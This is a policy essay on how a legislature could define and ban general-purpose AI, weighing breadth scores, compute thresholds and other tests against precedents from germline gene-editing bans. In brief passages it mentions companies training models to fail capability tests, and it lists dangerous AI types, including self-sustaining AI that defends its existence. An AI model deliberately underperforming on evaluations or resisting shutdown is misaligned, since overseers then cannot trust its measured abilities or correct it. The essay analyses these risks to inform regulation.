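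"A Definition of AGI" divides its definition into ten areas, adapted from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a model of human abilities that psychologists built from a century of intelligence tests. Each area is worth ten points, and a total of 100 means AGI. The paper scores two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

| Area | A typical task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
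| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that meets several constraints | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a few nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall what a user said yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil, without inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
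| Vision | Count the people in a picture | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | Transcribe a talk | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy text or do sums quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

As late as November 2026, *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still used the original scores, so an official who wanted a figure for GPT-6 Astra might have to run the tests. Anyone can run them by hand, because the framework specifies tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, but two graders may then reach different totals. That inconsistency is acceptable in research but not when a court is deciding whether a company has committed an offence.

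Psychologists settled on the structure of the ten areas in advance, so, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) observes, nobody can pass a system off as general by choosing only the areas where it does well. The paper also notes that the definition leaves out autonomy and doesn't settle whether it is enough for a model to perform well when a person prompts it.

Critics have mostly objected to how the points are added up. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, imagines a system that scores 90% on speed and zero on long-term memory. It would still get nine points for speed, though it could retain nothing between sessions. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes an alternative to the plain average. The choice of formula can greatly change the result. For example, multiplying GPT-5's ten scores together and taking the tenth root would give zero,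 because one of the scores is zero.

A strict formula of this kind may be useful for judging whether AGI has arrived, but it would work badly in a ban, because a developer could make any model legal by leaving out one ability. Developers could also evade a limit based on the plain average. If a law banned models that score 50 or more, GPT-5 would be illegal at 57, but a version with neither hearing nor vision would score at most 47 and be legal, even though it would be just as good at mathematics and writing.

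A much lower threshold would work better. A threshold of 25, just under GPT-4's score, would still ban the cut-down GPT-5, while narrow tools would remain legal by a wide margin. A perfect mathematics program would score about ten points, a perfect speech transcriber four, and a chess program perhaps none. The framework was meant to show how far AI is from AGI, but the low end of its scale is probably more useful to a legislature than the high end.

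Hendrycks and colleagues worry that companies will train on the test questions to inflate their scores, so they advise graders to rephrase the questions. Under a ban, companies would instead have an incentive to train models to fail, which rephrasing would not reliably expose. Graders also can't test a model before it is built.

### Training compute and type of output

The European Union already has a legal definition of a general-purpose AI model, which it uses to regulate such models rather than ban them. The EU's AI Act describes a model that shows "significant generality" and is "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks". The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) say that nobody can list all those tasks, and use a training compute threshold instead. The Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose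 if "its training compute is greater than 10²³ FLOP" and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For many language models, a short formula gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

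Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the pieces of text, often a word or part of one, on which it trains. The 6 comes from the work that each parameter does for each token. Producing a prediction takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to correct the parameter takes about four more. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs

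6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

which is 63 times the Commission's threshold. An inspector who doesn't know the size of the model can multiply the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The guidelines do this for a small language model that took 370,000 chip-hours, and get 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

Officials can apply this test before training starts, because a developer has to plan its computing in advance. They can't do that with any of the other tests that measure the model itself.

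The threshold of 10²³ floating-point operations is somewhat arbitrary. According to the guidelines, a developer would need roughly that much compute for a one-billion-parameter model with a large training dataset. The Commission's working paper had suggested 10²², according to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission raised the threshold because several of the small models it had based the lower one on were research projects by universities and nonprofits. When the guidelines came out, the research group Epoch AI knew of at least 201 models above 10²³ and another 126 that might be, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. A ban at 10²³ would have outlawed a large part of the industry's products, not just the most advanced models.

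The AI Act has a second threshold, 10²⁵ FLOP, above which the law presumes that a general model poses "systemic risk" and gives its developer extra duties. The model with 70 billion parameters falls below it. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass 10²⁵ within months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating the threshold even though experts and EU governments had urged it to. A fixed threshold becomes outdated because developers need less compute each year to reach a given ability.

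Compute alone also fails to separate general from narrow AI. *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (2024) gives the training compute of ESM3, a model for designing proteins, as 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which matches the announcement, Biohub's *ESM3*, and is more than ten times the Commission's threshold. (The formula gives only 4.5 × 10²³ for its 98 billion parameters and 771 billion tokens, but that token count includes each distinct token once, and the developers presumably trained on many of them several times.) The small language models that the Commission used to set its threshold took between 7.5 × 10²² and 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP, less than ESM3, so any compute limit that prohibited them would also prohibit ESM3.

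The condition about output solves this problem, because ESM3 generates proteins and the Commission counts only text, speech, images and video. The Commission gives most weight to language because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. There are exceptions in both directions. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP only to transcribe speech meets both conditions but isn't general, because it does one thing. A model below the threshold is general if it can competently do a wide range of tasks. These exceptions are sensible, but they require a judgement about breadth, which the compute threshold was meant to avoid.

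Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one, leaves a bigger gap. The European Commission doesn't count the compute that went into the large model. A company could therefore train a powerful model where that is legal, distil it, and import the small model, which falls under the limit. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes counting the compute of both models, which is the better rule for a ban.

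### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Aguirre's own test is whether a system combines three properties. A system has strong autonomy if it "is able to perform, or can easily be made to perform, many-step tasks" or complex real-world actions without significant human oversight. It has strong generality if it has a wide scope, does tasks it wasn't specifically trained for, and can learn new ones. It has strong intelligence if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best or, for a general model, across a broad range of tasks.

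Classifying AI systems by autonomy, generality and intelligence sorts familiar examples plausibly. A self-driving car is autonomous but not general. AlphaFold is intelligent but neither general nor autonomous. Aguirre rates GPT-4 as general only. He argues that systems with all three properties are the most dangerous, since they could replace people outright and would be the hardest to control.

Under his scheme, the developer of a system strong in all three would need a licence. A national authority would have to approve its safety plan before training and accept a detailed safety case before release. He would ban only models that exceeded 10²⁷ FLOP of training compute or a similar limit on running speed, until countries agreed to lift the cap. A legislature that wanted to rule out systems strong in all three would have to replace his licensing requirement with a ban.

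The test has no numerical threshold, and reasonable people will apply it differently. Aguirre counts MuZero, a DeepMind program that teaches itself board games and video games, as strongly general, while the Commission says a model that can only play chess or video games isn't general at all. Autonomy is even harder to judge. Aguirre says GPT-4 lacks it, but in the same essay he says developers can turn language models into agents by adding a software wrapper, and he admits that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that stays passive. If "can easily be made to" is taken literally, most capable language models are already autonomous.

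When Aguirre published the essay in March 2025, he knew of no system that met his full definition of AGI. Astra, which can hack without human guidance, arguably now has all three properties. The test was a way to stop such systems before they existed, but a legislature that adopted it today might ban a product already on sale.

### Dangerous abilities

A legislature could forget about generality and ban the abilities it fears. Hendrycks and colleagues define several kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI, and although they don't offer these definitions as a law, four of them could serve as a first draft:

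- "Pandemic AI" can "engineer and produce new, infectious, and virulent pathogens that could cause a pandemic".
- "Cyberwarfare AI" can design and carry out sophisticated attacks, in several stages, on critical infrastructure such as power grids.
- "Self-sustaining AI" can run indefinitely by itself, acquire resources and defend its existence.
- "Recursive AI" can do all the research needed to create markedly more advanced AI, with no human input.

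Such a list makes the purpose of the ban clear to the public. It also covers narrow systems that the other tests miss. For this reason, Aguirre makes an exception to his scheme and suggests stricter rules for an expert virology model, even if it is narrow and passive.

The wording would need revision. A lawyer could argue that a model that designs a pathogen but leaves the laboratory work to a person is legal because it doesn't "produce" anything. Measuring what a model can do is even harder. Testers can show that a model has an ability, but if they don't find one, they may just not have tried the right approach. They can't release a pathogen or attack a real power grid to make sure, so they have to rely on simulations and partial tests. The break-in at Hugging Face was about as realistic as evidence gets, but such evidence comes too late to prevent the harm.

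This test doesn't distinguish general from narrow AI. A general assistant with none of the four abilities would stay legal even if it replaced half the office workers in a country. A list of catastrophic abilities would do very little for people who want to refuse general AI because of what it does to work or culture.

### The developer's stated purpose

The easiest test is to read what the developer says the system is for. The AI Act uses such a test to decide whether a system is "high-risk", a classification that is separate from systemic risk and covers uses in fields such as hiring and policing. The Act defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use its provider intends, as shown in instructions, sales material, statements and technical documents. Under draft guidance from May 2026, summarised in Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the authorities would treat a system as intended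 for high-risk uses if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and doesn't exclude those uses.

A ban could use that default, so a model sold without a stated limit would count as general. Astra would, because of how OpenAI advertised it. But the next company would avoid the ban by selling the same model as a legal assistant. A test of purpose relies on the developer's claims, which match what the model can do only if the developer is honest.

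EU lawmakers seem to have seen this problem elsewhere. Their new prohibition on "nudifier" apps, which make fake sexual images of real people, covers systems sold for that purpose and also systems sold without reasonable safeguards against it, whatever the seller says about them. A ban on general AI could likewise treat a broad stated purpose as proof against a developer but disregard a narrow one unless technical limits backed it up.

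### Five hard cases

The table shows how each test classifies five systems whose status is debatable, with an ordinary general assistant for comparison. The breadth test bans anything that scores 25 or more. The compute test is the Commission's, with its exceptions. The combined test bans systems that combine strong autonomy, generality and intelligence. The abilities test bans any system with one of the four dangerous abilities, and the purpose test bans anything its developer offers for broad use. The verdicts are judgements, since nobody has run most of these tests on such systems.

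| System | Breadth | Compute and output | Combined properties | Dangerous abilities | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein model (ESM3) | Legal | Legal | Legal | Needs testing | Legal |
| Weather model | Legal | Legal | Legal | Legal | Legal |
| Coding agent built on a language model | Banned | Banned | Probably banned | Needs testing | Legal |
| General model fine-tuned for radiology | Probably banned | Original model banned | Unclear | Needs testing | Legal |
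| Robot-control model | Legal | Legal unless it also talks | Depends on its range of jobs | Probably legal | Depends on the advertising |
| General assistant | Banned | Banned | Depends on its autonomy | Needs testing | Banned |

The weather model is legal under every test, though a limit of 10²³ FLOP on compute alone would outlaw a large one. The Commission's guidelines give the example of a weather model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, which is out of scope because it produces no text or pictures and does only one kind of task.

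A coding agent writes and runs programs with little supervision. The Commission counts code as text, and an agent that can write any program can do many things besides programming, such as analysing a company's accounts or running a website, even if its developer sincerely describes it as a tool for programmers. It also has to understand requests in ordinary language, so developers usually start from a general model. Coding agents are among the most valuable AI products, so a legislature would come under heavy pressure to exempt them, and the exemption could easily become the main way around the ban.

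The radiology model raises the question of what the law bans. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on specialised data, here scans and doctors' reports. Suppose a medical company fine-tunes the 70-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens. By the formula, that takes 4.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, one fifteen-thousandth of the original training. Under the EU's rules, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original compute, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. Here that limit would be 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 5,000 times what the company used. This rule works for regulation because the original developer still has its own duties. Under a ban, the original model would be illegal, and the company would have nothing to fine-tune.

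A general model fine-tuned for radiology probably keeps most of its old abilities, even if the hospital's software lets doctors use it only to read scans. Officials would have to choose whether to test the model or the product built on it. Testing only the product would encourage companies to hide general models inside single-purpose software, but testing the model would outlaw many tools that nobody fears.

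With robots, everything depends on whether physical skill counts. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave it out, so a robot that could cook, clean and repair a car might score close to zero if it had no language. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) takes the opposite approach, in which sensing and movement make up half of a system's generality score:

generality = 0.5 × average cognitive score + 0.5 × sensorimotor score

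Each score runs from 0 to 1. A machine that moves perfectly but can't reason would get 0.5, and so would a brilliant model without a body, which doesn't help a legislature much. A ban would more sensibly treat a household robot as general because it does a wide range of jobs, and exempt a machine that only packs boxes.

The breadth and compute tests give the best results in these cases, and they make up for each other's weaknesses. A law could require permission for any training run that exceeds a compute threshold and will produce a model that outputs language, since officials can check both conditions in advance. A developer who believed its model was narrow could then apply for an exemption, and would have to prove this with a breadth test on the finished model or on smaller versions of it. A separate, short list of dangerous abilities could cover narrow models. Officials would still have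 considerable discretion over coding agents and fine-tuned models, and the law would miss small distilled models unless it counted all the compute used to produce them.

### Whether narrow tools can replace general ones

How much a society would lose by such a law depends partly on how much of general-purpose AI's work narrow tools can do. Narrow tools beat every human at Go, chess and poker, and they recognise speech and images quickly and cheaply. Aguirre notes that training AlphaFold took only about a hundred-thousandth of the compute used to train GPT-4. ESM3's developers used it to generate a new green fluorescent protein, a kind of glowing protein that biologists use to make cells visible.

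In each of these successes, researchers could state the task precisely and score the results, so a program could improve through training. Aguirre thinks the same is possible for nearly any well-defined task. He may be right, but much of what people do at work is not well defined. A lawyer advising a client has to find out what the client wants, judge which facts matter and explain the options, and no simple score covers all of that. Aguirre himself gives the example of driving, which looks narrow but requires extensive knowledge of the world to do safely.

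General models have also begun to outperform narrow tools in fields where those tools looked strongest. OpenAI, a company that builds general models, produced the solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which no specialised mathematics program had solved. Astra can write a game and find flaws in other people's software. Mathematics is weaker evidence for generality than it looks, because a computer can check a formal proof, which gives a narrow system a clear score to train on. A purpose-built prover might eventually have solved the problem too. But a society deciding in 2026 has to compare general systems that already produce such results with narrow ones that might do so later.

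Aguirre argues that people would lose "surprisingly little" by stopping short of AGI. He says physicists don't need an AI physicist because the world already has physicists who could use better tools. He accepts that cures would take longer and calls this "a real cost", but thinks the delay is worth accepting, since a society that waits can still build AGI later.

His argument is often useful to people who want to refuse general AI, but it doesn't show that a society could do without it. The "Tool AI" he wants to keep combines "human-competitive general-purpose AI, narrow AI, and guaranteed control". One design he expects to see would spend half the computing budget on a general model and half on making it superhuman at a few tasks. He also quotes Michael Webb, an economist formerly at DeepMind, who thought that models of GPT-4's size were enough for "20 or 30 years of incredible economic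 growth". These points are evidence that a society could freeze general AI at about its present level without great loss.

The engineer Eric Drexler has made a better case for separation. In his model, Comprehensive AI Services, people get broad capability from many AI systems, each with a bounded job, instead of from one agent that does everything. One service might translate a document, another check a contract, and another design and train new services as people need them. Nobody has to build a single machine with its own long-term goals, and people can inspect the work as it passes between systems. Aguirre cites the model with approval, though he concedes that such systems might take more engineering than one large network.

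Drexler's proposal may well make AI safer, but it fits awkwardly with a ban on general AI. A collection of services that covers every kind of mental work is general as a whole and would score highly on a breadth test. If the law tested each part separately, the collection might be legal, but so might a general model that a company had split up to disguise it. The collection also needs a component that understands the user's request and sends it to the right service, and at present the best tool for that is a general language model.

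The same problem affects many narrow products already on the market, which are general models with specialised training or small models distilled from large ones. If a ban applied only to new training runs, their makers could go on using existing models, which would gradually become outdated. If it applied to existing models too, the makers would have to train new ones from scratch on data from their own field. A hospital could return to image classifiers trained only on scans, which can flag a suspicious shadow but can't discuss the patient's history with a doctor.

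A legislature could try to save these products by allowing general models only inside products locked to a narrow use. Someone would then have to keep building the general models, and improve them for the products to improve. The law would ban only the release of general models, with a long list of licensed exceptions, and companies would keep the systems the public had voted to reject.

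## Learning from the bans on germline editing

Gene editing is the closest precedent for keeping a technology and forbidding one use of it. Doctors may change the DNA in a patient's blood or liver cells, where the change dies with the patient. But most countries with a policy forbid starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, because the child would pass the change on.

The same tools work on both sides of this line. CRISPR cuts a chosen stretch of DNA, and researchers use the cell's repair process to change the sequence. The sickle-cell treatment that regulators approved in 2023 uses CRISPR on patients' blood-forming cells. In Philadelphia, doctors changed a single letter of DNA in the liver cells of a baby with a dangerous metabolic disorder, according to Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026). If a scientist injected a similar treatment into a newly fertilised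 egg, it could alter every cell of the future child, including the child's eggs or sperm.

### How countries made the bans

The main international ban is Article 13 of the Oviedo Convention, a European treaty on medicine and human rights in force since 1999 (Center for Genetics and Society, *European Convention Continues to Ban Germline Editing*). It allows people to change the human genome only to prevent, diagnose or treat disease, and only if they don't aim to introduce "any modification in the genome of any descendants". A committee re-examined the article between 2020 and 2022 and left it unchanged. The Council of Europe's *Conclusions of the re-examination process of Article 13* (2022) clarified that scientists may edit embryos in research, with approval from an ethics or regulatory body, as long as nobody uses those embryos for procreation. Germany and the United Kingdom never joined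 the treaty but have their own bans.

In 2020 the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and three colleagues published a survey of 106 countries, 96 of which had some policy on editing human embryos, eggs or sperm. One of the four reports the results in the Center for Genetics and Society's *Assessing the Global Policy Landscape for Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing*. The center campaigns against heritable editing, but it published its source documents so that others could check the classifications.

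| Policy in the 96 countries | Editing to start a pregnancy | Editing in the laboratory only |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 70 | 19 |
| Prohibited with possible exceptions | 5 | 4 |
| Permitted | 0 | 11 |
| Unclear | 3 | 6 |
| No policy | 18 | 56 |

The agreement on banning pregnancies with edited embryos is remarkable, but it doesn't extend to research. In AI terms, most of these countries have banned release but not development.

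The totals also make the bans look somewhat stronger than they are. *Recent Developments in the Regulation of Heritable Human Genome Editing* points out that most of the written law predates gene editing and doesn't mention it, and that the survey counted guidelines as well as statutes. Guidelines usually carry no penalties. *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies* describes an earlier survey of 39 countries, in which 25 had bans in legislation and four, including China, had them only in guidelines.

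The United States uses an odder device, a clause of roughly 100 words that Congress has attached to the yearly bill funding the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) since the 2016 budget. Anyone who wants to test a new drug or biological product on people must first apply to the FDA. The clause forbids the agency to spend money on receiving an application that involves an embryo with a heritable modification, and it bars any such application from taking effect, as FDA Law Blog's *Riders on the Storm Part 1* explains. Because the agency can't consider a trial, nobody can lawfully start one. The clause doesn't stop laboratory research, and it lapses unless Congress renews it.

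Congress adopted this ban with very little discussion. *US Congress Moves to Block Human-Embryo Editing* (Reardon, 2015) reported that it first appeared in a House spending bill in June 2015. In May 2019 a subcommittee left it out of the next year's draft, and the full committee restored it by voice vote two weeks later. Roll Call's *Lawmakers put funding ban on human embryo gene editing research* (2019) records the arguments. Nita Lowey, who chaired the committee, complained that the House had originally added the clause without debate and that it was a blanket denial regardless of the merits of individual cases. Debbie Wasserman Schultz, who carries a mutation that raises the risk of breast cancer, said research might one day remove that mutation from her family tree. Sanford Bishop, who had removed the clause, accepted it as a safeguard until the health policy committees could deal with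 the question properly, but Congress was still using it in place of a proper law seven years later.

The clause counts as a democratic veto because elected representatives made it and can remove it, but it is a poor model of public deliberation.

### Who was to judge the "broad societal consensus"

In December 2015 the scientific academies of the United States, Britain and China held a summit on gene editing in Washington. Its twelve organisers included Baylis, the CRISPR pioneer Jennifer Doudna and the geneticist Eric Lander. They concluded in the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015) that it would be irresponsible to use germline editing on patients until scientists had resolved the questions of safety and efficacy and there was "broad societal consensus about the appropriateness of the proposed application".

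The organisers didn't say who would judge the consensus or how. They left regulation to each nation, but also called the human genome something "shared among all nations", so the consensus could have been that of one country or the whole world. They asked the academies to create a permanent international forum that would include patients, people with disabilities, faith leaders and members of the public. The forum would discuss, inform and recommend, but the organisers gave it no authority to declare that a consensus existed.

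They did declare that neither condition had yet been met, partly because many nations had bans. This is circular, because the lack of consensus was also their reason for holding back. A country that keeps its ban until there is consensus adds to the evidence that there is no consensus.

Nobody has formally judged whether the condition was met, and later committees changed it. The organisers of the second summit, in 2018, thought it was still too early for clinical trials, but added that "it is time to define a rigorous, responsible translational pathway toward such trials" (quoted in *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*). Their criteria required attention to the effects on society, which is a much weaker requirement than consensus. The organisers of the third summit, in 2023, said that societal discussion and policy debate had not "been concluded".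 This was also a different test, because a debate can conclude without agreement.

Professional bodies largely agreed for a time. *Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?* reviewed statements from around the world and found that most explicitly opposed heritable editing for the present. But most of the statements came from organisations in Europe and the United States, and agreement among professional societies doesn't mean that the wider society agrees.

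People with a stake in the answer have since offered their own evidence. When Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, announced that he wanted to invest in embryo editing, he displayed polling from a 2020 Pew Research Center survey of 20 countries. Majorities in all 20 favoured editing a baby's genes to treat a serious disease. But as Undark points out, majorities in 16 of those countries, and pluralities in three more, also considered research on gene editing a misuse of technology, even though the treatment would depend on that research. Campaigners on either side could use the survey to claim consensus.

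Citizens' juries have also considered genome editing, but none had the authority to declare the condition met. In 2025, ten years after the first summit, scholars were still proposing ways to hold the conversation. The Global Observatory for Genome Editing, a network of scholars, called for a new worldwide process to produce a charter on emerging technologies and human dignity, according to Spiked Media's *Global Observatory for Genome Editing 2025*. The condition of "strong public buy-in" in the Statement on Superintelligence would face the same problem.

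### The births of 2018 and the call for a moratorium

In November 2018, just before the second summit opened in Hong Kong, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. The father had HIV, and He Jiankui had tried to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein that the virus uses to enter cells. A third child was born from another edited embryo. The medical case for the editing was weak, because clinics could already prevent a father from passing on HIV by washing his sperm.

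China's ban was only a guideline. He Jiankui and two collaborators forged ethics documents, according to USC's *Build-A-Baby*, and a court convicted him of illegal medical practice, sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan. China later strengthened its law and made implanting an edited embryo a specific crime. Scientists condemned him almost unanimously, but the gene-edited children had already been born and nobody could undo the edits.

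In March 2019 Lander, the CRISPR pioneers Feng Zhang and Emmanuelle Charpentier, and others called in the journal *Nature* for a global moratorium on heritable editing. They supported research on embryos and the treatment of body cells. Under their plan, governments would voluntarily promise not to allow any clinical use for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could allow a particular use if it gave public notice, consulted other countries, examined the case openly and found broad societal consensus among its own people. Each government would judge whether its own country had reached that consensus. Governments never put the plan into effect.

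Within months, a Russian biologist, Denis Rebrikov, tested the norm by announcing that he wanted to produce more edited babies. Russia's health ministry said it was too early to do so, and no birth is known to have followed.

### New companies and a ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 three organisations of scientists and companies that work on gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year global moratorium on editing the human germline. The Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) argues that the methods aren't safe, that patients have no compelling need for them, and that the world lacks the regulators and the ethical agreement to proceed. The organisations asked governments to strengthen legal bans, and asked institutions to deny funding, academic credit, equipment and materials to anyone who pursued unsanctioned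 work. BioNews' *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline* notes that the appeal has no legal force.

They repeated the call in November, after companies had begun to argue publicly that the technology was ready. In ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025), they said heritable editing must stay off-limits until there was robust governance, a compelling medical justification and safety data across several generations. They wanted that data from monkeys first, and collecting it could easily take more than the ten years they had asked for.

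Manhattan Project, later renamed Manhattan Genomics, was the first company to announce that it hoped to make gene-edited babies. Its co-founder Cathy Tie told NPR (2025) that she wanted to do it "in the light, with transparency and with good intentions". The company closed in March 2026 after a dispute between its founders, and Tie started another, Origin Genomics. By September, Origin was testing its technique on cells in New York, according to *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (Stein, 2026). Preventive, which Armstrong backs, said in 2025 that it had raised $30 million. Another company, Bootstrap Bio, aims to make genetic technology as ordinary as eyeglasses and advertises the prospect of "smart genes".

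Stein (2025) reports in *The quest to create genetically modified babies is getting a reboot* that He Jiankui, now out of prison, has also promised to resume work on edited babies.

Some of these companies have looked abroad. The Wall Street Journal reported that Preventive was considering experiments in the United Arab Emirates. NewsNation's *Genetically engineered babies* reports that the company has denied working towards a gene-edited baby and says it does only preclinical research. At a conference in Berkeley in 2025, Max Berry, co-founder of Nucleostream, said that with good funding "you could probably get this done" in another country within 12 to 24 months, although the three organisations had estimated that just understanding the risks would take much more than a decade.

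The US ban survived this pressure in the House. Manhattan Genomics had lobbied for a revision, and some observers had expected the Trump administration to loosen the ban because the administration favours deregulation and fertility treatment. But the Republicans who run the House Appropriations Committee listed the clause among the achievements of their 2027 spending bill in *Committee Approves FY27 Agriculture, Rural Development, Food and Drug*. The House narrowly passed the bill on 4 June 2026 (Heller, 2026, *House OKs Agriculture spending bill with 'modest' cuts*). The narrow margin had to do with cuts to farm and food programmes, so it reveals little about support for the ban. A clause like this can survive in a spending bill because few members want to fight over it.

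### How well the bans have held

The bans have held very well, judging by the number of known births. In eight years, only one scientist is publicly known to have broken them, and three children were born from the embryos he edited. There could be more such children, because the world learned about these three only when the scientist sought publicity. A clinic that edited an embryo for parents who wanted privacy might never be discovered.

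Laboratory research has continued throughout, mostly legally, and is gradually removing the safety objection to what the bans forbid. In June 2026 a team under Dieter Egli at Columbia University reported editing human embryos at the single-cell stage by base editing, a newer method that changes DNA letters without cutting both strands. The team wanted to find out whether base editing avoids the damage that CRISPR had caused in earlier attempts, and it didn't start any pregnancies. Nucleus Genomics, an embryo-screening company, supported the work. Alexis Komor, a pioneer of gene editing, said the work may have broken a "gentleman's agreement" among researchers, according to Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"*. A laboratory at the University of Cambridge has also been using base editing, according to KSL's *Gene-edited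 babies are now closer to becoming a reality*.

Investment in embryo editing has grown from almost nothing to tens of millions of dollars, which is still tiny for biotechnology. The biologist Aleksei Mikhalchenko told Undark that in his six years in the field he had seen no sign of anyone wanting to take embryo editing to the clinic until several companies appeared in 2025.

One reading of this record is that the norm worked. Harrington, Preventive's founder, has estimated that editing an embryo could cost as little as a few thousand dollars, and many fertility clinics could attempt it if a molecular biologist helped them. Yet almost nobody tried. License terms also reinforced the ban. The Broad Institute, which licenses base editing and other leading CRISPR methods, forbids its licensees to use them for germline modification. Even Tie promised that Origin Genomics would work only in the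 United States and obey its rules. The scholar Ben Hurlbut thinks the American clause has "held a line" and bought time for discussion.

The other reading is that hardly anyone had a good reason to break the ban. Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can have several embryos tested and choose a healthy one. If each parent carries one faulty copy of a gene and the disease requires two, each embryo has a one in four chance of being affected, and the chance that four embryos are all affected is 1 in 256. Editing is the only way to have a healthy child genetically related to both parents when every embryo will inherit the disease, for example because both parents have two faulty copies. A 2019 analysis of 19 disorders estimated that this applied to fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States. For sickle-cell disease in sub-Saharan Africa, it may apply to thousands of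 couples.

The technique also worked poorly. In one 2020 study, nearly nine in ten cells showed signs of edits in the wrong place. CRISPR often changes only some of an embryo's cells, and doctors can't check them all without destroying the embryo. A clinic that ignored the law would have been offering a dangerous service to very few customers.

Mitochondrial replacement offers a rough test of these readings. Mitochondria power cells and have a little DNA of their own, which children inherit from their mothers. Doctors can replace faulty mitochondria with a donor's, which changes what descendants inherit but leaves the DNA in the cell's nucleus alone. The British parliament legalised the technique in 2015, once it looked practical and there were families who needed it, and ten years later doctors reported eight births. The American budget clause blocks the same treatment. Britain's decision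 supports the sceptical reading, because it allowed a heritable change once there was a real use for it, but Britain kept its ban on editing embryos' nuclear DNA for pregnancies.

The sceptical reading seems to explain more of the record before 2025. The norm surely helped, partly by keeping investors away and so delaying the improvements that would have made editing worth buying. It has only begun to face a harder test, as editing becomes more accurate. In a recent study in body cells, prime editing, another newer method, produced fewer than one unwanted insertion or deletion per 500 edits. Demand may grow too, since people who would once have died young of genetic diseases can now live long enough to have children and pass on the mutations. Berry also told the Berkeley conference that the real market was enhancement. Most experts doubt that editing could raise intelligence, which depends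 on very many genes, but if it ever did, far more than a dozen parents would be interested.

### Where general AI differs

The biggest difference between germline editing and general-purpose AI is commercial value. Governments banned edited babies before anyone could make them, so no customer lost anything. A ban on general-purpose AI would take away or freeze something that more than a billion people use, and would strand data centres that cost far more than all embryo-editing companies combined have raised.

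The gene therapy industry also has a commercial reason to support the germline ban. The Alliance for Regenerative Medicine represents more than 400 members that develop or support treatments for body cells, and a scandal over edited babies could destroy public trust in their products. General AI has no comparable opponent in its own industry. Google DeepMind makes both AlphaFold and general models, and many sellers of narrow products depend on general models. A company that earns all its revenue from narrow AI might welcome a ban on general AI, but such companies would first have to organise.

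Fewer actors can train a leading general-purpose AI model than can edit human embryos, which makes AI easier to control in that respect. He Jiankui needed only a small team and access to a fertility clinic, while training a leading model takes an enormous number of specialised chips, which only a few companies and governments can assemble. This advantage applies to the most advanced models and will shrink as training gets cheaper. It hardly applies to models that anyone can already download.

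An inspector could walk past a laboratory where someone was editing an embryo and notice nothing. A data centre with 100,000 chips is easier to detect because it needs a large building and a great deal of electricity. But once a model exists, a thief can copy it onto a few disks, which can't be done with an edited embryo.

The line is also much clearer for germline editing than for general-purpose AI. A court can usually determine from records and genetic tests whether a clinic transferred an edited embryo to a woman's womb. Accidental changes to sperm and mitochondrial replacement are harder to classify, but there are few such cases. With AI, the tests of generality give conflicting results for coding agents and fine-tuned models. AI development also has no distinct step comparable to starting a pregnancy, because a model becomes more capable gradually during training.

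A law on general AI would have to cover an earlier stage of development than the germline bans do, because an unreleased AI model can do harm outside the laboratory, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. An edit to an embryo in a dish can't spread to anyone else, so a country can allow research and forbid pregnancies, though people who regard an early embryo as a person will object to the research too.

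Military interest makes general AI harder still to restrain. A government that wanted genetically enhanced soldiers would have to wait about eighteen years for the first recruits, and could not be sure the edits had worked. General AI can already find security flaws, analyse intelligence and write software. Governments therefore lose almost nothing by keeping a germline ban that a rival breaks, but they may fear that a rival's general AI would put them at a serious disadvantage.

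### Mirror-image bacteria

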